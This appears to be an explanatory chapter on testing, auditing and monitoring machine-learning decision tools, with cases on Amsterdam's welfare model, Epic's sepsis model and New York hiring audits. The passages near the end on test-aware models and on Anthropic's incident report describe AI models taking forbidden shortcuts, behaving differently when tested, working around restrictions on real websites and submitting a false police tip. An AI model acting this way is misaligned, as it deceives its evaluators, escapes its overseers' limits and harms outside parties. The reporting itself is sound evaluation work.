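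Wadduwage and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits, which they divided into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They rotated the first group by 45 degrees and treated the rotation as the genuine signal. The p-value for one type of network dropped to 0.008. A laboratory that always mounted resistant samples at an angle would get the same low p-value from an accident of its procedure.

Without any rotation, the same network still told the two groups apart with about 98.5% accuracy, and its p-value was above 0.9. It could sort new handwriting into the two groups, but the digits 0 to 4 share no visible property, so it could have learned any other division of the ten digits equally well. Whether this matters depends on the use. A model that recognises known strains may suit a hospital that sees only those strains, but there is no reason to expect it to work on a new strain.

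### Equal scores and different decisions

Models with equal test scores can disagree about individuals, which Buda and colleagues call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the vendor trains a second model that also makes 320 mistakes on the 2,000 applications. If both models are wrong on the same 240, each is wrong on another 80 that the other gets right. They therefore disagree on 160 applications, and each is right on 80 of them. Both models are 84% accurate, so their accuracy gives no reason to prefer one model's decision on any of the 160.

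Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) used ProPublica's data on COMPAS to measure how much predictions differ between models with nearly equal accuracy. One model was only 1% less accurate than the best one but made a different prediction for more than 17% of defendants. For 44% of defendants, the prediction depended on which of the nearly equally accurate models one chose.

If the tool flags an applicant whom the second model would pass, the vendor's test score is a poor answer to her complaint, because a model with the same score would have passed her. The flag may still be right. The city could run several models and, before delaying a payment, have a caseworker look at any application on which the models disagree. Agreement wouldn't prove that the decision was right, since both models are wrong about the same 240 applications, perhaps because they trained on the same bad labels.

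The same difficulty arises when the vendor retrains the tool and keeps quoting the old test. *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) gives the example of a bank with a well-tested credit model. The bank trains a second model on the same records with different settings, and a third on records from a local branch. Ceragioli and Primiero treat both as copies of the first and define four grades of trustworthiness, based on how many of the original's outputs a copy preserves and how closely. An auditor can use these grades to say how much of the old evidence still applies. But a faithful copy also preserves the original's mistakes, which in this example include discrimination against some groups.

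### Mistakes that may follow a real pattern

Some errors look so strange that people assume the system has malfunctioned, as when a classifier labels a panda as a gibbon after a change to the picture that nobody can see. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that people may be too quick to assume this. He cited experiments suggesting that such changes can involve patterns that people can't perceive but that are useful for prediction.

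In one of these experiments, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) altered pictures very slightly so that an existing classifier mistook each one for something else, such as a dog for a cat. They then relabelled each picture with the mistaken category and trained a new classifier on them. Most of the labels looked plainly wrong to a person. Yet the new classifier classified about 63% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten categories. The tiny alterations must have contained real information about what cats and dogs look like in photographs.

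Some of these patterns may be artefacts of the way neural networks process data, and Buckner thinks we need a theory of these artefacts to tell which patterns are reliable. Still, his argument means that a strange error isn't necessarily a malfunction. To show that it is one, a critic has to appeal to what the system is for. If software is supposed to name what people see in a picture, "gibbon" is wrong, whatever pattern produced it. If it is supposed to predict which patients will fall ill, the fact that doctors can't see the pattern is not by itself an objection.

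Suppose the city's tool flags an application that gives the rent as 700 but passes it when the figure is 703. This could reflect a real pattern, even though it looks absurd. People who guess their rent may tend to write round numbers, while people who copy it from the lease write the exact figure, so round numbers could predict faults. The charity can still object that the tool penalises tenants whose rent is exactly 700, or that the pattern will disappear once applicants hear about it. These objections are about what the tool should do, and they can be valid even if the pattern is real.

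### Experimental validity

If a good score can come from a shortcut, we need to say what a test result justifies believing. In *From Coding To Curing*, Angius and Plebe (2023) argue that correctness is the wrong standard for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. An ordinary program is correct if it meets its specification. A deep learning model's behavior depends much more on how engineers select and prepare its training data, which Angius and Plebe call "curing", than on its algorithms. They propose judging such a model by its experimental validity, as scientists might judge a computer simulation.

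Manganini explains that this requires the structure of a usable computational model to match that of a mathematical model that is fit for purpose. For the city, the computational model is the trained tool, and the mathematical model describes how likely each kind of application is to be faulty. The tool is usable if the city can carry out the analysis it wants and build such a description from it. The description is fit for purpose if it represents some of the variables and relationships the city needs.

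To build an ordinary simulation, of the weather for example, scientists write down equations and translate them into a program. In machine learning, training produces the program, and someone has to work out afterwards what mathematical function it computes. That function may have too many variables for anyone to take in. Because there are no equations to check the program against, its validity depends on comparing its outputs with the world.

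A learned model has no specification, and this account doesn't require one, but it does require knowing the model's purpose. A tool that uses the first digit of the reference number may be fit for describing which old files went to specialists, but it is unfit for screening new applications. Only someone who knows what the city wants can say which purpose counts.

### Comparing the model's probabilities with the world's

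To make the idea of a match more precise, Manganini starts from three relations that computer scientists use to compare a program with the system it represents. In a bisimulation, the program shows all the behaviours of the target system and no others. In a simulation, it shows only behaviours of the target but may leave some out. In an approximate simulation, it shows some of the target's behaviours and also some that the target lacks.

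These relations don't fit machine learning as they stand, because a learned model is probabilistic and an observer can see only part of what it does. Manganini therefore defines weaker versions of them.

- **Weak bisimulation:** the model shows only behaviours whose probabilities match those in the target.
- **Weak simulation:** the model shows only behaviours to which it gives at least the probability they have in the target.
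- **Weak approximate simulation:** the probabilities of some of the model's behaviours match those in the target, but those of others don't.

Suppose 70% of applications with a particular set of features are sound, 20% lack a document and 10% state a wrong amount. The table shows the probabilities that three models, each satisfying one of the definitions, might give for such an application.

| Outcome | Real share | Weak bisimulation | Weak simulation | Weak approximate simulation |
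|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Missing document | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Wrong amount | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Duplicate claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Manganini writes that only a perfect classifier could achieve weak bisimulation. She associates weak simulation with underfitting, in which a model is too simple to capture everything in the target. The model in the table never predicts the outcome "wrong amount" and overstates the other two outcomes. She associates weak approximate simulation with overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. The last model predicts duplicate claims, which never occur among these applications.

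The definitions give some odd results when applied literally. Probabilities add up to 1, so a model that overstates some outcomes must understate others, and weak simulation allows this only if the model leaves those others out entirely. Suppose a fourth model gives probabilities of 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04 for the three outcomes that occur. It is closer to the real shares than the weak simulation in the table, but it satisfies none of the definitions, because it understates at least one outcome without leaving it out and matches none of the shares exactly. A model that gives 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10 counts as a weak approximate simulation because its last figure is right, although the other two are far off.

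The criteria therefore need a tolerance. They would need one anyway, because nobody can observe an exact match. For example, if 20 of 100 applications lack a document, the 95% margin is about 8 percentage points either way. The BRIO tool already measures the distance between distributions and compares it with a threshold, which might provide that tolerance. Manganini describes her definitions as groundwork and leaves formally developing the criteria to later work. In *Defining Formal Validity Criteria for Machine Learning Models* (2026), she and Giuseppe Primiero write that the task is also hard because the target system is no longer available for direct investigation.

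The auditor has to check the tool against data in place of the target, so a tool that relies on a shortcut can still pass. In the test set with the renumbered files, 150 of the 170 applications whose numbers begin with 9 are faulty, or 88%, compared with 50 of the other 830, or 6%. A tool that gave these two probabilities would match the fault rates in both groups perfectly. But it would give every new application a probability of 6%, because none of their numbers begin with 9, although 20% of them are faulty. Matching the test data is evidence that the tool's probabilities match the world only if the test data resemble the cases the tool will be used on.

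### Trusting a process with a good record

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) offer a different basis for trust, which they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, we trust our eyesight in daylight without knowing how it works. Durán and Formanek argue that researchers can likewise be justified in believing the results of a reliable computer simulation, even if nobody fully understands it. Evidence of reliability includes tests against data, checks that small changes in the assumptions don't overturn the results, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

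This suits learned models, whose workings are often too complex to follow. It also gives more weight to a test score that other evidence supports. A vendor who quoted a single score would have a much weaker case than one who could show that the tool had worked in five cities, that caseworkers had confirmed its flags, and that trivial changes to an application rarely affected its decisions.

The main objection is that a record covers only conditions like those in which it was compiled. *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction* (2026) calls the underlying assumption the "uniformity of nature", the idea that past cases are a guide to future ones because the world will not change drastically. The tool that relies on the reference number is reliable for old files and has an excellent record on them, but it is useless for new applications, and no one could tell this from the record alone.

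Even when nothing changes, it can be unclear which process has the good record. The city's tool flagged 400 applications, 240 of them correctly, so its precision is 60%. Suppose 50 of the flagged applicants were self-employed and only 10 of those flags were right. Precision is then 20% for the self-employed and 66% for everyone else it flagged. A self-employed applicant could reasonably say that the 20% figure is the one that matters in her case, though she may also belong to a smaller group with a different record.

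As a reliabilist can reply, every method of learning from experience has these limits, including a caseworker's judgement. But the city often knows how the future will differ from the test. It knows that new files have no specialist numbers, and it would know if it were about to redesign the form. In such cases it needs a reason to think the tool will still work, and a way to notice if it doesn't.

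Tests can also differ from use because some language models often recognise that they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models also speculate about what a test is for and occasionally behave differently as a result. When that happens, their behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of what they will do in use.

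Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports tentative results from a task that tempted models to cheat. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version. But Hsu and Arnesen found that six models behaved less safely in evaluations than in comparable real use, and that telling the models they were in a test had no significant effect. Correctly describing the test's purpose to them improved the results substantially, while describing it incorrectly made the results substantially worse.

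## Finding failures while the system is in use

A tool can pass all its developers' tests and still do badly once it is in use. This happened in Amsterdam with a tool much like the invented city's, and Amsterdam disclosed enough for outsiders to work out what went wrong.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker screens the application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that in 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. The city wanted it to flag fewer people and to be right more often about those it flagged.

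The model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

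The city chose the false positive share as its fairness standard, which is the fraction of everyone in a group who were wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports calculated that share and three other measures for the first model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged ÷ everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged ÷ sound (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
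| Wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's standard, the false positive share, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often. By the false positive rate the difference was 70%, and by the last measure Dutch applicants were worse off. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications in these data and 60% of the others deserved investigation. A group with fewer sound applications can have the same false positive share as another group but a higher false positive rate. If the share were 15% in both groups, the rate would be 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for the rest. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

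The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

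The city then reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. A case's weight is usually the number of cases with its group and label that one would expect if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. In the invented city, 400 of 2,000 applications are faulty, so one would expect 200 in each group. Group A has 300, so each gets a weight of 0.67, while group B has 100, so each gets a weight of 2. Sound applications get 1.14 in group A and 0.89 in group B. After this, 20% of the weighted cases in each group are faulty, and features that stand in for the group are less useful in training. Amsterdam likewise gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications deserved investigation and more to those whose applications were sound.

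Reweighting removed most of the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked whether the model treated parents differently.

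### What the live pilot added

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

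The city had seen no sign of either problem in the rehearsal. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low, which would explain the extra flags and would have been easy to correct, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Chance might explain part of the difference between men and women. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men (15%) and 146 of the women (18.3%). The women's rate is 22% higher, but the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.4 to 6.9 percentage points, which includes zero. If the model had wrongly flagged 30% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be well outside the range of chance. The comparison by sex was also one of several, which makes it more likely that a gap would appear by chance. The increase in flags is a more reliable finding because it is based on all the applications, not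 only the wrongly flagged ones in each group.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. With the invented counts, detecting the gap with 80% power would take about 2,050 men and 2,050 women, and a year of applications at the pilot's pace would have included that many. But the city had set out to show that the tool was fair, so it did not need proof of bias to stop. De Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating.

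The published accounts disagree about how the pilot worked. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. The city's own entry in the public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes employees who checked the applications the model flagged and could still refer others. The entry lists the tool as out of use, but the version last changed in September 2025 still includes claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and screens better than staff.

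### Comparing a tool with caseworkers

Amsterdam dropped Smart Check and went back to caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why we hold AI systems to a higher standard than people. One possible answer is that a tool repeats the same mistake in every application, while caseworkers differ from one another. Anke van der Vliet, who sits on a council representing benefit recipients, rejected the choice between the tool and the caseworkers. She thought the existing process discriminated too, and wanted the city to deal with living costs and the paperwork it demands.

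A fair comparison gives the tool and the caseworkers the same applications. Suppose that in the invented city each screens 500 applications without seeing the other's decisions, and each flags 100. They agree on 70. Any faults among those 70 count equally for both, so the city needs to investigate only the 30 that the tool alone flagged and the 30 that the caseworkers alone flagged. If 18 of the tool's 30 are faulty and 12 of the caseworkers' 30 are, the tool finds six more faults for the same number of investigations. A difference that small could easily be chance, so the city would have to continue the comparison for longer. The investigators also shouldn't know whether the tool or the caseworkers flagged an application.

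If the tool flags 150 applications and the caseworkers flag 100, their results are harder to compare. The tool will probably find more faults but also lead to more investigations of people who did nothing wrong. The city has to decide how many needless investigations it will accept for each extra fault found.

### How data change after a test

Problem cases were probably much more common in Smart Check's training data than among new applicants. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it processes in use. The effect of a shift depends on what has changed.

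In a covariate shift, the mix of applications changes, but applications with the same features are faulty as often as before. For example, a factory closes and many newly unemployed people apply. In a label shift, faults become more or less common, but faulty and sound applications each look the same as before. In a concept shift, the relation between features and outcome changes. For example, if a new rule stops people from claiming the cost of a parking space, applications that include this cost are now faulty, although they were sound last year.

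A label shift makes scores wrong by a predictable amount. Suppose half of Smart Check's training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of new applications did. (The 7% is a rough guide, because it is the share that caseworkers flagged.) The model flagged scores above 0.56. If the scores were calibrated on the training data, a score of 0.56 meant odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27, compared with average odds of 1. Among new applications, the average odds are 0.07 to 0.93, or 0.075. Multiplying 1.27 by 0.075 gives odds of 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. On these assumptions, the model would flag people with about a 9% chance of deserving investigation, rather than the 56% their scores imply.

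### Monitoring in five steps

The invented city can look for such changes every month, starting with the checks that cost least.

1. It compares the inputs with those in the test data. If the housing office switches from monthly to weekly rents, the median rent drops from, say, 800 to about 185, and anyone who looks at the figures will notice.
2. It compares the scores and the share of applications flagged.
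3. It uses the scores to estimate how accurate the tool still is.
4. It collects the results of investigations as they come in and recalculates precision.
5. It has caseworkers check a random sample, including applications that the tool passed, since otherwise nobody learns which of those were faulty.

The first two checks detect changes, which may not be errors. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After COVID-19 arrived, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. But hospitals were treating sicker patients,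 and COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, so some of the additional alerts may have been right, and only checking the patients could show which.

The tool can also fail while its inputs and scores look normal. After the rule about parking spaces changes, for example, applicants may fill in the form exactly as before, and the tool then passes one faulty application after another.

### Estimating accuracy from the scores

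If a tool's scores are calibrated, they are enough to estimate its accuracy without checking any applications. A flag with score p is right with probability p, and a pass with score p is right with probability 1 − p. The average of these probabilities over all the decisions is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the city's tool gives a score of 0.6 to the 400 applications it flags and 0.1 to the 1,600 it passes. Its estimated accuracy is (400 × 0.6 + 1,600 × 0.9)/2,000, or 84%, which matches the tables. The next month, more applications look doubtful, and the tool gives a score of 0.6 to 800 and 0.1 to 1,200. The estimate falls to 78%. If each score still corresponds to the same probability as before, the new estimate is correct, and the city learns of the decline weeks before the first investigations end.

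Suppose the numbers return to 400 and 1,600, but the rules have changed and 30% of the passed applications are faulty instead of 10%. The scores are the same as in the first month, so the estimate is again 84%. The true accuracy is (240 + 1,120)/2,000, or 68%. The method can't detect the drop because it assumes that the relation between features and outcome hasn't changed. It also fails after a label shift like the one in Amsterdam, where a score of 0.56 might mean a probability of only 9%.

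Even a covariate shift can mislead the city if the scores are calibrated only on average. The tool's precision was 20% for the 50 self-employed people it flagged and 66% for the other 350. If 200 of the next 400 flagged people are self-employed, precision would fall to about 43%, but the precision estimated from the scores would still be 60%.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) proposes a variant that chooses a confidence threshold on labelled data, so that the share of cases above it equals the known accuracy. The share of new cases above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy on those cases. The paper also proves that no such method works for every kind of shift, so each relies on some assumption about what has stayed the same. The city can use these estimates as an early warning, but it still needs real outcomes.

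### Late and altered outcomes

Outcomes often arrive late, so *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring an earlier outcome in the meantime. If a model predicts whether patients will survive 30 days, a hospital can check how well it predicts survival for five days and treat a drop as an early warning, or "canary". The city could use the first comparison of an application with its documents, which takes a few days, while it waits weeks for the full investigation.

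Simple investigations probably finish first, so the first results from March will look different from the complete results from January. The city should compare March's results after 30 days with January's results after 30 days.

People who act on a prediction can change the outcome used to judge it. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) explain in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that clinicians who respond to a warning may prevent the event it predicted. A good warning then looks like a false one. The benefits office has the same problem if a flagged applicant corrects the form before a caseworker examines it and records the application as sound. The city can avoid this by keeping a copy of the application the tool processed and judging that copy. A hospital can't do the same, because it has no record of what would have happened to the patient without the warning.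 It can run a new model for a few months without showing anyone the warnings, but only the results from that period avoid the problem.

### Setting an alarm

Suppose caseworkers finish investigating 100 flagged applications each week. Precision is 60%, so they should find 40 wrong flags on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 4.9. The city wants an alarm if wrong flags become more common, so it has to choose how many to allow in a week before the alarm goes off.

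| Alarm when wrong flags reach | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 55 | 11 years | 5 weeks |

The lower limit suits a city that can investigate a false alarm in an afternoon. The higher limit is better if a false alarm would force the city to suspend the tool. With several alarms, the lower limit quickly becomes a problem, because staff who have investigated several false alarms may ignore the next one. If the city monitors 15 features separately, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week, it will get about one false alarm every seven weeks from the features alone.

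The city can do better by carrying evidence over from week to week, as sequential tests do. One such test, the cumulative sum chart, adds up how far each week's count exceeds 45, which is halfway between the normal 40 and the 50 the city worries about. Counts below 45 reduce the total, but never below zero. If the counts are 46, 48, 51 and 50, the totals are 1, 4, 10 and 15. With a limit of 12, the alarm sounds in the fourth week, although no single week reached 55. By a standard approximation, this chart gives false alarms about as rarely as the limit of 55 does, but detects a rise to 50% in about three weeks.

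Charts won't help much with rare failures. If the tool wrongly flags a few more self-employed applicants each month, the total may not change noticeably, and the city would have to chart that group separately and wait longer to detect the problem. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. The city should first look for a broken data feed or a changed form, which are easy to check, and then have caseworkers review recent cases before anyone retrains the model.

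### The Epic sepsis model

The sepsis model whose alerts multiplied during the pandemic comes from Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it before researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in 2021. Across the 38,455 hospital stays they examined, 7% of which involved sepsis, the model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

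The model gave alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%. It flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases before they began, a sensitivity (the share of cases found) of 33%. Its precision was 12%, so about seven in eight patients with alerts did not have sepsis. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he called Epic's reliance on billing codes imprecise and not "clinically meaningful". The university's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports later research that found the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

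In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, cite Epic's figures for August 2025, when 95 health care organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the first. They tracked both versions across 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, setting each version's threshold so that it caught 60% of the sepsis cases analysed.

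| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Precision | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better in every health system. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different result. The analysis left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic does not consider the scores reliable that early. In Michigan these were 30% of the sepsis cases, and counting them as missed lowers the share caught there from 60% to 42%.

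The alerts may have influenced the labels as well. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt them to do so. Such prompting would make the model look more accurate, the opposite of the distortion Ansari and colleagues describe. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version was introduced, which suggests the effect was small. However, the old version had already been sending alerts, so the effect could be present in both periods.

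Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* by studying 31,951 stays during which the second version ran silently. When they counted each stay once, the model's AUC was 0.86 and its precision was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. But the model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes. When they tested each hour how well the latest scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and the precision was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

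Counting once per stay favours the model. For patients with sepsis, this method uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alerts. Other patients usually stayed for only a few hours, so the model had little time to give a false alert. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse who has to respond to each alert experiences. The two studies aren't fully comparable, because Tuttle and colleagues used the model without local adjustment. In the other study, the AUC for sepsis within 12 hours was between 0.75 and 0.85, but a hospital still had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case.

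Hospitals often silence further alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden of alerts, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated it, the AUC fell to 0.53. They suspect that an early false alert often silenced a later correct one. To find out how well its alerts work, a hospital therefore has to test the model together with its own silencing rule. Neither group measured whether the alerts saved lives.

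### What incident reports can show

Monitoring detects the kinds of failure that someone chose to measure. Users can report others, but only if they recognise them as failures.

American rules for medical devices define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or "otherwise perform as intended". The specifications include every claim on the device's label, so the definition combines two of the standards that the charity could use, the vendor's claims and the intended use. It is easy to apply to a pump that stops, but harder to apply to a cancer detector labelled as finding 90% of tumours. One missed tumour is consistent with that specification, so a doctor has no obvious malfunction to report. If the detector finds only 70%, this could be shown only by checking its results for many patients.

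Medical device manufacturers must report a malfunction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they can choose whether to report other malfunctions.

*More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) analysed 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning. In 82% of them, the main contributor was a problem with the data going into the device, such as a poor image. Only 7% involved problems with how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) reviewed reports on devices approved from 2010 to 2023 and concluded that the reporting system is not good enough to assess their safety.

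These studies describe the failures people report, and the mix of actual failures may be quite different. People notice a blurred image more easily than a plausible wrong answer, so the 82% doesn't show that the learned models themselves rarely fail.

The number of reports depends on how many failures occur, how many of them people notice, and how many of those they report. The city's tool wrongly flags 160 of 2,000 applications. If a quarter of the people affected realise that the tool was involved, and a tenth of those complain, the city receives four complaints. It receives none about the 160 faulty applications that the tool passed, because those applicants get their money. If complaints rise from four to twelve, the tool may be making three times as many errors, or a newspaper article may have told people whom to contact.

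Reports are still valuable because one well-documented case proves that a failure can happen. The charity could ask for the details behind each complaint, search the tool's records for similar cases, and then use a random sample to estimate how often the failure occurs.

### Failures found by later review

People find some failures only when they go back through the records. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

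In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so its recipients had little reason to trace it. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". A lack of complaints during those two months was not evidence that the model had behaved as intended.

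A small random review would probably have missed the tip too. If one session in 10,000 contains such an action, a reviewer who reads 300 sessions chosen at random has a 3% chance of seeing one, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. A reviewer can work more efficiently by searching all the records for a particular kind of event, such as a form sent to an outside website, and reading only the sessions that contain it. The search will miss failures that nobody thought to look for, so the number it finds is a minimum. It also works only if the developer has kept the records. Similarly, the city can't re-examine last year's flags unless it saved the applications, the scores and the version of the tool that produced them.

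## Judging an audit report and who has to prove a malfunction

Suppose the city answers the charity's complaints by publishing a report in which a consulting firm concludes that the tool "passed a bias audit". The charity should look for the answers to seven questions before relying on that conclusion.

1. Which version did the firm test? The city may have changed the model or the threshold since then.
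2. Which applications did it use? Results for last year's applicants, or another city's, may not hold for people applying now.
3. What standard did the tool pass? It could be the contract, the law or a comparison of flagging rates.
4. Whose labels did the firm use? If it used none, it can't report any error rates.
5. How uncertain are the figures? The reader needs at least the number of cases behind each rate.
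6. Who paid for the audit, and could they choose the questions or edit the text?
7. What did the firm leave out?

### New York's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that makes hiring or promotion decisions or substantially assists with them. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

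The auditor compares the sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. The main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a category / selection rate of the category selected most often

If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can hide a large gap. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 200, of whom 160 are men. The published ratio is 1.00, even though women get a quarter as many interviews as men.

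The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

This invented summary follows the law's format, with only two racial groups for simplicity.

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 2,000 | 840 | 42% | 0.84 |
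| White | 3,000 | 1,440 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Black | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 0.83 |
| White men | 1,500 | 780 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 500 | 220 | 44% | 0.85 |
| White women | 1,500 | 660 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Black women | 500 | 180 | 36% | 0.69 |

The ratios for sex and race look similar, but the ratio for Black women is much lower than either. A reader can use the counts to work out the uncertainty, which the law doesn't require the auditor to report. The 95% interval for Black women runs from 0.61 to 0.79. With a tenth as many applicants, it would run from 0.46 to 1.03, and the same ratio of 0.69 would be very weak evidence of a disparity.

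The other questions are harder to answer from the table. The auditor used no labels, so nobody can tell whether the tool picks good candidates from any group. The city's rules allow employers to pool their data, so this employer's applicants may be a small part of the sample. If another 6,000 people didn't state their sex or race, the ratios describe only 40% of the applicants. The law bars auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but either company can pay for the audit. The law doesn't require comparisons by age or disability.

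Two earlier audits of hiring tools show why the last two questions matter. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit of the screening company Pymetrics that found no bias above the chosen threshold. Pymetrics had funded the audit, helped set its scope and co-authored the audit paper, and the auditors did not examine combinations such as Black women. Another vendor, HireVue, hired an independent firm that found no bias, but the audit excluded HireVue's most controversial features, including facial analysis.

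### Who complies

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for the documents that Local Law 144 requires and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 95% of employers without an audit report didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other criterion or overrides a person's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters also read the résumés can decide that it is exempt and publish nothing, and outsiders can't distinguish it from an employer that is breaking the law.

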